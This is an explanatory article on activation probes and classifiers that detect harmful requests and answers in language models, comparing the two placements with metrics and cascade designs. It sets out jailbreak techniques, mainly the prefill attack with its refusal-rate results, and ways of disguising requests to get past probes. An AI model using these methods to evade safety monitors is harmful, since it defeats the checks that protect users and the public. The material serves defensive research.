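# Detecting harmful use of language models from the request or from the answer: activation probes before and during generation

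## What probes and refusals are, and where a probe can read

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on very large collections of writing and offer them as assistants that write answers to people's requests. Most requests are harmless, but a few are for help with building weapons, breaking into computers or hurting somebody. The companies train the model to decline these requests. Because people keep finding ways around that training, they also add separate detectors that monitor requests and answers. One kind of detector that needs little computation is a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally. Developers can apply a probe to the request, before the model has written anything, or to the answer, as the model writes it. Which placement works better, and whether using both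 is worthwhile, depends on how a language model processes text.

### From a prompt to an activation

Language models process text as tokens, each about a word or less. The software first wraps the user's request in a template, which adds a few marker tokens to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model processes this whole prompt in a single computation, the prompt pass, and produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, runs the model on it, and repeats until the answer is complete. Reading a 500-token request therefore takes one pass, while generating a 500-token answer takes about 500.

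Each pass goes through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. At every layer the model computes one vector per token, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and that vector is the activation. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the activation of token *t* at layer *l* as

h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + Attn(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

At each token *t*, the layer takes the vector from the layer below and adds two terms to it. The MLP term comes from a small neural network that works on that token alone. The attention term is a weighted mixture of information from only token *t* and the tokens before it. So the activation at the last token of a prompt can hold information about the entire request, and the activation at the tenth token of an answer can hold information about the request and the nine answer tokens before it.

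### The probe itself

A linear probe turns an activation into a probability with one line of arithmetic:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a vector of weights of the same length, w·h is their dot product, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. The probe gives 0.5 when w·h + b is 0, 0.88 when it is 2, and 0.02 when it is −4. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it.

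To train a probe, a developer collects texts with a label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), runs the model on them, saves the activations, and adjusts w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which is small when harmful examples get a high p and harmless ones a low p. The language model stays fixed. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) with about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which tried to extract information about building bioweapons. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), Llorente-Saguer found a usable direction from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The simplest version of the method subtracts the average harmless activation from the average harmful one.

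A prompt has many tokens, each with its own activations, so the developer must choose which ones the probe uses. It can read only the last token, average over all tokens, or score every token and take the peak of a running average. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that plain averaging did badly, which they attributed to long prompts, where averaging dilutes a short dangerous passage. The running average did better. The choice also changes what the probe learns. Llorente-Saguer fitted one direction to the largest values across a prompt's tokens and another to the last token only. The two were about 73 degrees apart, though both separated harmful from harmless prompts well. Probes therefore do not all find a single "harm" direction inside the model.

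Probes are popular because they need very little extra compute, since the model has to compute its activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate text-reading model of modest size.

A probe's main weakness is its training data, because it learns whatever separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones. In the public datasets that Llorente-Saguer used, the harmful prompts all ended in a full stop and the harmless ones mostly did not. A classifier could have sorted them almost perfectly by punctuation alone, so the study removed the final punctuation before fitting anything. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained probes for 55 categories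 of harm on ten prompts each. Mean accuracy was 0.90 on held-out prompts from the same source and 0.65 on prompts from other datasets.

### One request and the five places to stop it

Suppose somebody asks an assistant for instructions for making a nerve agent in a home kitchen.

A request probe reads activations after the prompt pass, when every token of the request has an activation and the model has not yet generated any of the answer. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system can block the request or pass it to a slower, better detector in an arrangement called a cascade. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied request probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models.

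If nothing blocks a harmful request, a model with ordinary safety training will normally write a refusal, a sentence or two declining to help. No separate detector is involved. The refusal can fail even when the model's activations distinguish the request well from a harmless one, so a request probe can catch a harmful request that the model is about to obey. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's own words and at the last token of the template that follows. Activations grouped mainly by whether the instruction was harmful at the first point, and mainly by whether the model went on to refuse at the second. Harmful instructions that the model obeyed still fell mostly among the harmful ones at the first point. When the researchers deleted the closing template tokens, the refusal rate of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, on plainly harmful instructions fell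 from 96.0% to 58.9%. Llorente-Saguer found that probes separated harmful from harmless prompts about as well in model variants whose makers had removed the refusal behaviour.

A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request that gets past the model's refusal. Once the model begins to answer, a generation probe scores the activation of each new token and can halt the answer partway. Training such a probe takes some care, because the opening words of a harmful answer are usually harmless. An output-only classifier is a separate model that reads the answer without the request. An exchange classifier, also a separate model, reads the request and the answer so far, and updates its classification as further batches of tokens arrive.

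Real systems combine these approaches. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe an earlier Anthropic safeguard that paired an output-only classifier with a second text model that read only the request. They then replaced both with one exchange classifier. Their latest system runs a probe on every exchange during generation, escalates about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier, and combines the two scores.

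### What an answer token carries over from the request

An output-only classifier computes a function of y, the answer up to token *t*. An exchange classifier computes a function of both y and the request x. A generation probe computes w·h + b, where h is the activation at token *t*. Attention mixes information from the request into h, so the probe, unlike an output-only classifier, can use x as well as y.

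The sentence "Keep it below sixty degrees and add the second bottle drop by drop" could belong to a recipe for a sauce or to the synthesis of a poison. An output-only classifier given just this sentence must return the same score in both conversations, whereas a generation probe receives different activations in each. There is reason to expect this difference to be relevant, because the model has to represent what is in the bottle to write a sensible next sentence.

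Attention allows information from the request to reach later tokens, but it doesn't ensure that the information arrives in a form that a probe's direction w picks out. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) found that, in many disguised requests, a probe scored the tokens of the embedded harmful request high but the prompt's final token low, even though attention gave that final token access to everything before it. An exchange classifier receives the request word for word, whereas a generation probe receives only what remains of it in one vector per layer, which may not be enough.

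### Harm in the request and harm in the answer

Developers can train a probe on either of two labels, "this request seeks harm" or "this answer contains harm". Either label can be true when the other is false, though the two are easy to confuse.

If the model refuses the kitchen chemist's request, the request is harmful but the answer is not. Text classifiers have made this distinction for some time. *WildGuard* (2024), a moderation model, separately classifies whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is a refusal and whether the answer is harmful. *GLiGuard* (2026) marks the answer as safe whenever it detects a refusal.

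*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example of the opposite case from OpenAI. A user asks, in the dry style of an engineering exercise, what current, battery and wiring will reliably ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. The user could well be someone who sets up fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full, with a parts list. When the user asked for the same details but opened with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", o3 refused. Both requests were for the same information, so if the answer is dangerous, it is equally dangerous in both cases. OpenAI concluded that training should judge the output rather than the user's apparent intent, and trained GPT-5 that way.

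In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had annotators at Microsoft label 1,250 requests and their answers separately on a four-step severity scale. The answer was less harmful than the request in 61% of pairs and more harmful in 3.2%, or 40 pairs. Of those 40, 32 began with a request rated entirely safe. Reviewing answers only after harmful requests would have missed all 32 and caught 77% of the harmful answers, and about 87% of the reviewed answers would have been harmless. These results are not a strong argument for reading answers, because 29 of the 32 missed answers were at the lowest harmful level and none were at the highest. The annotators also wrote the requests to cover every level of severity, so the percentages don't describe ordinary traffic.

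Where a probe reads activations and what its label describes can vary independently, which makes published results hard to compare. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues read and labelled the request. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes probes on answer tokens, where each token takes the label of the whole answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used one label for the entire exchange. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) describes a probe that reads activations before the first answer token but estimates the probability that the request will elicit a harmful response. If a request probe flags the nerve-agent request and the model would have refused it anyway, the flag is correct under the request label but a false alarm under the answer label.

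### Measuring a detector

Turning a probe's score into a decision requires a threshold. Suppose a probe scores four harmful requests at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the four harmful requests (a true-positive rate of 75%) and one of the five harmless ones (a false-positive rate of 20%). Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the false-positive rate to zero and the true-positive rate to 50%.

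AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the harmful request scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) uses AUROC because it doesn't depend on a threshold and works with unequal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. These are fair reasons when a researcher wants to know, say, which layer of a model best separates two kinds of text.

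AUROC is a poor guide to deployment because harmful requests are rare. In a hypothetical service where 100 of a million daily requests are harmful, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate flags about 10,000 harmless requests. Even if it catches every harmful request, only about one flag in a hundred is correct. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, it flags about 1,000 harmless requests, and about one flag in eleven is correct. AUROC averages the true-positive rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, but an operator who can't tolerate more than 0.1% will only use the first thousandth of that range.

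AUROC averages over all false-positive rates, so it can hide differences at low ones, as Llorente-Saguer's measurements show. Two ways of fitting a probe had AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.975, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the better one caught 80% of harmful prompts and the other 71%. A publicly available safety classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 caught 30%.

Developers who run these systems therefore set thresholds that keep false alarms rare. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set their classifiers' thresholds so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's real traffic in a month-long trial. An earlier version had raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%, and Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* lists the resulting user frustration among that version's drawbacks. At Google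 DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds with a formula that weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Measuring performance at such low false-positive rates takes a lot of harmless text, since 0.1% of a thousand examples is only one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues judged the true-positive rate at any single false-positive rate too noisy, so they averaged it over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, spaced logarithmically.

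A probe's false-positive rate also depends on the harmless text used to measure it. Doda's probes caught about 95% of plainly harmful requests, but at the same threshold they flagged 23% to 36% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports 29% to 42% for prompts of that kind, and finds that a threshold set on one dataset does not carry over to another. These rates are not directly comparable with the 0.1% on WildChat, because XSTest consists of prompts chosen to cause false alarms, while WildChat is mostly ordinary requests.

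## The case for reading the request

If an operator blocks the nerve-agent request because of a request probe's score, the model never writes any part of a synthesis route. The operator doesn't have to remove a partial answer from the user's screen or judge how much of it was already usable, and saves the compute needed to generate it. In a cascade, only the few users whose requests get borderline scores wait for the slower detector.

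The probe also adds almost nothing to the cost of serving the model, whereas a separate classifier has to process the whole request again. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report that using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, as a safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the cost of serving Sonnet by about 25%.

### Cheap detectors against separate classifiers

To reduce that overhead, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues built detectors that reuse the guarded model's computations and read only the prompt. They reasoned that a prompt classifier can share computation with the guarded model because both receive the same text. They also noted that input tokens make up most of the tokens a service processes, so savings there matter most. For example, a user may paste in a long contract to ask one question about it, and in a conversation the software resubmits all earlier turns, including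 the model's answers, with each new message.

Both reasons are about efficiency, and neither is evidence that a request reveals harm better than an answer does. The argument from volume weakens when the detector is a probe, because an operator with enough compute to probe the long prompt also has enough to probe the short answer. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that probes would have an advantage on answers too, since they can score each token as the model samples, while a separate classifier lags by at least one pass.

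The researchers made about 4,000 of the study's harmful test prompts by taking a fixed list of dangerous biology questions and disguising them in various ways, some of which were absent from the training data. The other 2,500 were written by people Anthropic had invited to attack an earlier safeguard, and all of these prompts had drawn a harmful answer from the model. The harmless set included many prompts that look suspicious.

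The researchers ran separate classifiers of several sizes on these prompts. The smallest used 0.6% as much compute as the guarded model, and the largest used as much as the model itself. They compared these classifiers with linear probes and with a retrained final layer. To make the retrained layer, they trained a copy of the model's last layer to complete a sentence about the prompt with "harmful" or "not", reusing the computation from the layers below. Because the copy branches off from the main model, the assistant's answers stay the same.

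| Detector | Added compute, as a share of the guarded model's | Detection, against separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest (0.6%) |
| Probe with a running average | 0.1% | Between the 2% and the 9% classifier |
| Probe after an appended question | 3% | Between the 2% and the 9% classifier |
| One retrained final layer | 4.25% | About level with the 25% classifier |

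The 0.1% and 4.25% figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential. The appended question in the third row asks the model whether the preceding dialogue contains information that enables biological harm, and the probe reads the activation at the end of that question. Adding the question requires extra compute and causes some delay, and it did not improve detection over the plain running average.

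Retraining more layers didn't help either. The researchers tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 and found no clear trend, which suggests that performance depends mostly on the large model's existing representation. Another of their results supports this. On text resembling the training data, the retrained layer had a much higher loss than separate classifiers that did equally well on the test set. Its advantage appeared only on unfamiliar prompts, and the researchers attribute that advantage to the size of the underlying model.

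They then used each cheap detector as the first stage of a cascade, with the full-size classifier as the second. If c₁ is the cost of the first stage, c₂ the cost of the second, and f the fraction of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on, the average cost is

c₁ + f·c₂

If a probe uses 0.1% of the model's own compute and passes 5% of harmless prompts to a classifier as large as the model, screening those prompts takes 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1% of the model's compute, instead of 100%. In the experiments, using a running-average probe or a single retrained layer as the first stage cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of detection. Some combinations slightly outperformed the full-size classifier alone. The researchers think this is because the two stages make different mistakes, so a lenient first stage removes many prompts that the second would have flagged wrongly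 and few that it would have flagged correctly.

One large gap in these results, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody had attacked the detectors themselves. The human attackers had worked against Claude 3.5 models without knowing about the probes, which read the activations of a Claude 3 Sonnet model. A direct attack on a probe might work better than one on a separate classifier, because the probe sits inside the model that the attacker is already manipulating. A two-stage system has a further weakness, since an attacker who can make the low-compute first stage confident that a prompt is harmless doesn't have to get past the second.

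### Google's request probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind also probed the prompt tokens. Its cyberattack probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, built by Kramár and colleagues, combine the activations of every prompt token at one middle layer into a single score. Kramár and colleagues list probes on the model's outputs as future work, and they did not test whether any detector could flag an answer partway through.

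Their main difficulty was length, because Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens and a harmful request can sit anywhere among them. The researchers built test prompts by attaching a short harmful request to long stretches of ordinary code, at the start, at the end or just before the last block. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88%, even though it did well on short prompts. Their preferred design takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It missed 3% and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts. The team trained it only on short prompts, which avoided the 22-fold increase in cost that came with training on long ones.

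Kramár and colleagues also used a cascade, with two thresholds instead of one. It uses the probe's classification when the probe's score is very low or very high, and a prompted language model's classification otherwise. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash run on every prompt, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the researchers advise caution about which method ranks first.

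The paper's findings informed Google's live probes, but it does not claim that the preferred probe is the deployed one, and the error rates above come from its test sets rather than the live system. It also says that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The preferred probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

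### What the request reveals about the answer

The detectors described so far all classify the request as harmful or harmless. An operator may care more about whether the answer will be harmful, and some researchers claim that activations before the first answer token can predict this too. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, a logistic probe on the final input token reached an AUROC above 0.9 on held-out data in open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Early and late layers did about equally well. The most informative layer varied from model to model, so the researchers combined the scores of several layers.

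The probe's only purpose is to protect a model during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts it to a new task. When the probe gives a batch of examples a high score, the procedure holds the model closer to its original, safer behaviour. No probe runs once the model is deployed, so the paper offers no evidence about live detection. It is also hard to use as evidence about answers, because the paper describes the probe sometimes as predicting harmful intent and sometimes as predicting a harmful response. Before any fine-tuning, the models gave harmful answers to between 0.3% and 9% of the harmful test prompts, so predicting one is not the same as predicting the other. The probe could reach its high AUROC by recognising harmful requests, with no information about which of them the model will comply with.

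*Prefix Probing* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) assesses the likely answer more directly, without reading activations. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to openings that agree and openings that refuse, which takes about as long as producing one token. But the method depends on the model's inclination to refuse, which a successful jailbreak presumably removes.

### The prefill attack

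The best argument for the request probe is the prefill attack, which can get past a model's refusals without changing the request. Some software lets the user write the first words of the assistant's turn. An attacker writes something like "Sure, here is", and the model continues from there because it was trained to continue text. Models that refuse almost every plainly harmful request will often answer as though they had already agreed.

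In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) examined what happens inside the model when this works. The study used four small open models: Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion and Phi-3-mini with 3.8 billion. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a public list, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The probe was a logistic regression on the activation at the last prompt token, before any of the supplied words. Kwon trained it on requests with no attack. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list.

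| Model | Refusal rate, plain request | Refusal rate, with prefill | Mean probe score, requests the model obeyed | Mean probe score, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.975 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.981 | 0.048 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.958 | 0.044 |
| Phi-3-mini-3.8B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.907 | 0.122 |

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a three-word opening cut refusals from 100 out of 100 to 3 out of 100, while the probe gave the 97 requests that the model no longer refused an average score of 0.975. A missing refusal phrase doesn't prove that the answer was harmful, so Kwon also checked a sample of 50 of the model's answers under attack. Of the 48 that were not refusals, 45 contained coherent harmful content. Six different agreeable openings cut refusals from 100% to between 0% and 37%, so the effect didn't depend on one particular wording.

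The refusal rate also fell in two larger models, from 0.98 to 0.24 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 1.00 to 0.15 on Phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters and heavier safety training.

The attack cannot change the probe's score because attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The prefilled words come after the last prompt token, so they cannot affect that token's activation at any layer, or any score that a probe computes from it.

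The probe flagged 100% of the attacked AdvBench requests and none of the harmless Alpaca instructions, but Kwon doesn't present this perfect record as a detection result. The probe's input contains no trace of the attack, so the figures only measure its ordinary accuracy on plain, fairly easy requests. The study does support the claim that a prefill can't affect a detector that reads only the request. Kwon notes that text classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard are immune in the same way when operators run them on the prompt, as many already do.

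The comparison between obeyed and refused requests also needs care. Kwon reports that obeyed requests scored as high as refused ones on Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.975 against 0.966). Under the full attack almost nothing was refused, so the refused group consists of the harmful requests in the condition without the prefill. The two groups therefore contain largely the same requests, and their scores could hardly have differed.

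A weaker prefill, "I understand you're asking", gave a more informative test, because the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and obeyed the other 29. The harm probe's score predicted whether the model would refuse with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer, which is well short of what an operator would need to forecast the answer. Under the full-strength attack, a request probe can still flag the request but can't forecast the answer, because its score is the same before a refusal without the three words and before a harmful answer with them.

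### Why the model obeys a request it represents as harmful

Kwon then asked why the harm information at the end of the prompt fails to produce a refusal. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, Kwon cut the attention from the first nine generated tokens back to the prefilled words. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and harmful content fell from 51% of answers to 18%. Cutting an equal amount of attention to other prompt tokens had almost no effect, and neither did making the same cut later in the answer. The prefill therefore has its effect during the first few tokens of the answer.

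The same cut in the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%. The base model has no refusal to suppress, yet it depends just as much on the opening words. The prefill therefore probably works because language models continue a text in the direction it began, not because it switches off a safety mechanism. Safety training seems to add a modest tendency to refuse, which the opening words outweigh.

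Kwon tried to use the harm information to repair the model's behaviour by adding the probe's direction back into the activations during the attack. The best setting restored refusal on 83% of harmful requests, but the model then also refused 40% of harmless ones. Adding the direction only at the answer's positions restored refusal on 48% of harmful requests, while the model refused 12% of harmless ones. Blocking requests whose score passes a threshold works better than any correction Kwon found.

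### How far the guarantee reaches

Kwon ran the main experiments on very small models and did not test any as large as those the leading companies deploy. The argument for the guarantee, which rests on the order of computation, holds for a model of any size in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. But size could change how well the activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and how easily a prefill overcomes refusal. The attack was already weaker at 7 billion parameters.

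A more serious limitation is that the probe had learned the phrasing of AdvBench. Its average score was 0.97 on AdvBench requests but 0.49 on the harmful questions in XSTest, which are phrased differently. That is just under the 0.5 threshold for flagging a request. Training on a second harmful dataset raised the XSTest average to 0.89, but it also raised the false alarm rate on XSTest's harmless questions from 12% to 64%. Although a prefill can't affect the probe, the probe still misses the harmful requests it would have missed without the attack.

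The guarantee also no longer holds once the attacker changes the request. Doda's probes missed requests wrapped in disguising text, and encoding the prompts weakened the signal in Kwon's own tests. An attacker can alter the request to get past the probe and also write the start of the answer to get past the refusal. This prefill doesn't make the request easier for the probe to detect. A prefill attack on a hosted service is possible only if the operator lets users write the start of the answer. People who run an open model on their own computers can always do so, but they can also leave out the probe.

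### Before or after the supplied words

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) appeared to contradict all this, but its empirical results are unsupported, according to a note Mitra added to the second version in November 2026 after finding errors in the evaluation code. This applies to both claims in the first version, from June 2026, that defences which inspect activations at prompt time are structurally blind to prefill attacks, and that a probe on the first few generated tokens stops them. The measurements are therefore not evidence against request probes or for generation probes.

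Mitra maintains that one theoretical argument survives. If a defence intervenes only when an activation lies outside a region typical of harmless prompts, an attack that places the activation inside that region will get through, and checking again at each new token doesn't help while the activation stays there. This is true, but it does little more than describe how a threshold works. To apply to prefill attacks in particular, the argument also needs the premise that supplied words move the activation into the harmless region, or at least make the defence misread it. Mitra took that premise from the experiments that the note now calls unsupported.

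Even without the errors, the two papers would not have disagreed, because their methods read different tokens. Suppose an attacker sends the nerve-agent request and prefills the answer with "Sure, here is". Kwon's probe reads the last token before "Sure". Mitra's prompt-time defences read the last token of the whole input, which in a prefill attack is the last token the attacker supplied. Both positions come before the model generates anything, so both can be called "prompt time". But the attacker chose the token at Mitra's position and the ones just before it, and can therefore influence the activation there.

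Kwon measured how supplied words influence the activation along the harm probe's direction. On harmful requests with no attack, the value at the start of the answer was 2.80. On the same requests, it was 0.22 after "Sure, here is" and −0.82 after the innocent "Here's a fun fact:". Kwon treats these numbers as an illustration only, since the value seems to follow whichever words occupy that position. They still suggest that an operator can't expect a probe trained at the end of the request to give the same protection when applied after the supplied words. A probe trained for the later position might do better, but the measurement doesn't show whether it would.

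An operator needs to know which tokens the probe's final score depends on. A probe that reads only the last input token is vulnerable to prefilled openings if the software simply takes the last token it receives, but safe if the software locates the end of the user's turn. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest another remedy, which is to append a question about the whole dialogue after any prefilled text. Their training data included prefilled openings.

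A probe that keeps the peak of a running average is partly protected against a prefill, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the answer. The prefill doesn't change the running averages over the request's tokens, and taking the maximum over more tokens can't lower the score. If the request alone crosses the threshold, no prefill can bring the score back down. A plain average over all tokens lacks this protection, because each harmless-looking token the attacker supplies pulls it towards zero.

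## The case for reading the answer as it is written

An operator who relies on a request probe has to decide whether to block a request without knowing what the model will write. A generation probe scores the answer, which is the text that could cause harm. If the model refuses the nerve-agent request, the operator has nothing to block, and if it complies, the probe can score the synthesis route itself.

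Reading the answer matters most when the request doesn't settle whether the answer will be harmful. If a novelist asks for a scene in which an old chemist teaches an apprentice, the model may write about the two characters, or it may write out quantities and temperatures. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a text classifier for answers, lists similar cases: conversations that escalate slowly over many turns, role-plays that drift, and jailbreaks whose harmful content appears only once the model starts to answer. An operator who blocks on the request has to treat all such novelists alike, but one who reads the answers can stop the few that turn into instructions and leave the rest alone.

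The answer can also expose a request that the user has hidden. Attackers got past an earlier Anthropic safeguard by scattering the words of a harmful question across the functions of a codebase, then telling the model to piece the question together and answer it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that these attacks often became detectable once the model began to respond, because it reassembled the fragments in its answer. Attackers can tell the model to disguise its answer too, which makes detection harder.

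Reading the answer also gives a detector more information. A detector with the request and fifty tokens of the answer could always ignore the answer, so the best possible detector of that kind can't be worse than the best possible detector with the request alone. But an actual probe has to learn from labelled examples which activations indicate harm, and labelling is the main difficulty for generation probes.

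### One label for hundreds of verdicts

A generation probe has to classify the answer at every token, but the available labels nearly always cover a whole exchange. Alibaba trained its guard model Qwen3Guard on labels for individual tokens, which its developers made by generating several continuations from each point in an answer and counting how many were unsafe. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) notes that this takes a lot of computation, since a model has to write and judge many continuations for every prefix.

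The obvious shortcut is to give every token the label of its exchange and train with ordinary cross-entropy. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues explain why this fails with a pair of exchanges that share a harmless opening. Suppose two conversations begin with the same question about storing solvents and the same first paragraph of advice. Conversation A then moves on to making a poison gas, so its label is 1. Conversation B stays with ventilation and fire doors, so its label is 0. Later tokens can't change earlier activations, so throughout the shared opening the probe must return the same probability p in both conversations. At each shared token, the two cross-entropy terms add up to

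−log p − log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = 0.5. Training therefore pushes the probe towards 0.5 on a paragraph about storing solvents. If nine in ten training conversations with that opening ended badly, the minimum would be at 0.9. In a system where a single high score halts the answer, such a probe would cut off B in its first paragraph.

### Averaging over sixteen tokens

The method in *Constitutional Classifiers++* changes the training in two ways. At each token t, the probe computes a raw score z(t) = w·h(t) + b, where h(t) now joins the activations of every layer end to end in one long vector. Instead of applying the sigmoid to that score directly, the method first averages it with the scores of the 15 tokens before it:

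z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] / 16

If one stray token scores 8 and the fifteen before it score −4, the stray token alone would give a probability of 0.9997, but the average of all sixteen is −3.25, which gives 0.04. A real synthesis route should keep the scores high for many tokens in a row, which raises the average. But averaging also dilutes very short harmful passages. Four tokens at 8 and twelve at −4 average −1, which gives a probability of 0.27.

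The loss skips the first 15 positions because they have no full window, and an exchange shorter than 16 tokens gets a single prediction from all its tokens. In use, the probe replaces the sliding average with an exponential moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight. This requires storing only one number per conversation instead of the last 16 scores.

### Weighting the loss towards the highest scores

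The second change decides how much each token counts. The loss for an exchange with label y is

loss = Σ weight(t) · CE(y, sigmoid(z̄(t)))

weight(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z̄(s)/τ)

where CE is the cross-entropy from a single prediction and both sums run over all the scored positions in the exchange. The weights add up to 1, and positions with high scores get nearly all of it. The temperature τ controls how sharply. Near zero, only the highest score counts, and at very large values all positions count equally. The researchers used τ = 1.

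A made-up exchange with four scored positions shows the effect. The loss columns give the cross-entropy at each position under either label.

| Position | Smoothed score | Weight | Loss if the label is harmful | Loss if the label is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 0.001 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | −4 | 0.001 | 4.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −2 | 0.007 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.992 | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| Total with equal weights | | | 2.55 | 0.80 |
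| Total with softmax weights | | | 0.07 | 3.02 |

If the exchange is harmful, ordinary training penalises the probe heavily for its low scores on the opening, while the weighted loss hardly penalises it. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss penalises the one confident false alarm nearly four times as heavily as equal weights would. The heavier penalty suits a system in which one false alarm ends the answer.

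In A, the later tokens about poison gas score high and take almost all the weight, so the label of 1 has little effect on the score of the shared opening. In B, no later tokens dominate, so the opening keeps its share of the weight and the label of 0 lowers its score. If the weights depended on the size of the score regardless of sign, a confidently harmless opening would count heavily in A, and the loss would penalize the probe for scoring it correctly.

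A weakness of the scheme is that it weights tokens by the probe's own scores, which mean little at the start of training. The *SingProbe Technical Report* warns that tokens with accidentally high scores can then take most of the weight and amplify the noise. It therefore multiplies the scores inside the softmax by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with the spread of the probe's predictions. When the predictions are all alike, the factor is near zero and every token counts about equally. As the predictions spread out, higher-scoring tokens get more weight.

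In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba train a detector to call the first ten tokens of every answer harmless, give the last ten the answer's label, and change its verdict as rarely as possible in between. The detector is larger than a linear probe, with 20 million parameters and a running memory of earlier tokens. To test the assumption that answers open harmlessly, they had a language model find the first harmful word in each sample. That word fell within the first ten tokens in only 1.25% of samples.

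They measured the training problem with an ablation, training versions of the detector with parts of the method left out. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the true-positive rate) and is high only when both are. They trained the detector with memory on the last token alone and tested it on answers from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter open model. Its F1 was 0.843 when they took its verdict at the end of the answer, but 0.509 when any single token could trigger a flag, as it would in a live system. With the new loss, the two figures were 0.846 and 0.833. A test that scored only finished answers would have missed this difference, because the final verdicts were about equally good.

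### Layers and cost

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained their probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about a quarter of their synthetic exchanges, because more data didn't help. A larger classifier labeled the exchanges with probabilities instead of zeros and ones, although zeros and ones worked about as well.

Each design choice was tested by its attack success rate, the share of harmful answers that the detector failed to flag. Probes with neither averaging nor weighting did worst. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best. A window of about 16 tokens beat both shorter and longer ones.

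The researchers also tried a loss that uses the highest score so far as the prediction at each token. In principle this matches streaming detection exactly, since a flag can't be undone. But only the highest-scoring position then affects the probe's weights, which makes training difficult. A version that shifted gradually from ordinary predictions to the running maximum also did worse than the weighted softmax.

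The probe that read every layer had the lowest attack success rate, about 1.4%. Probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse.

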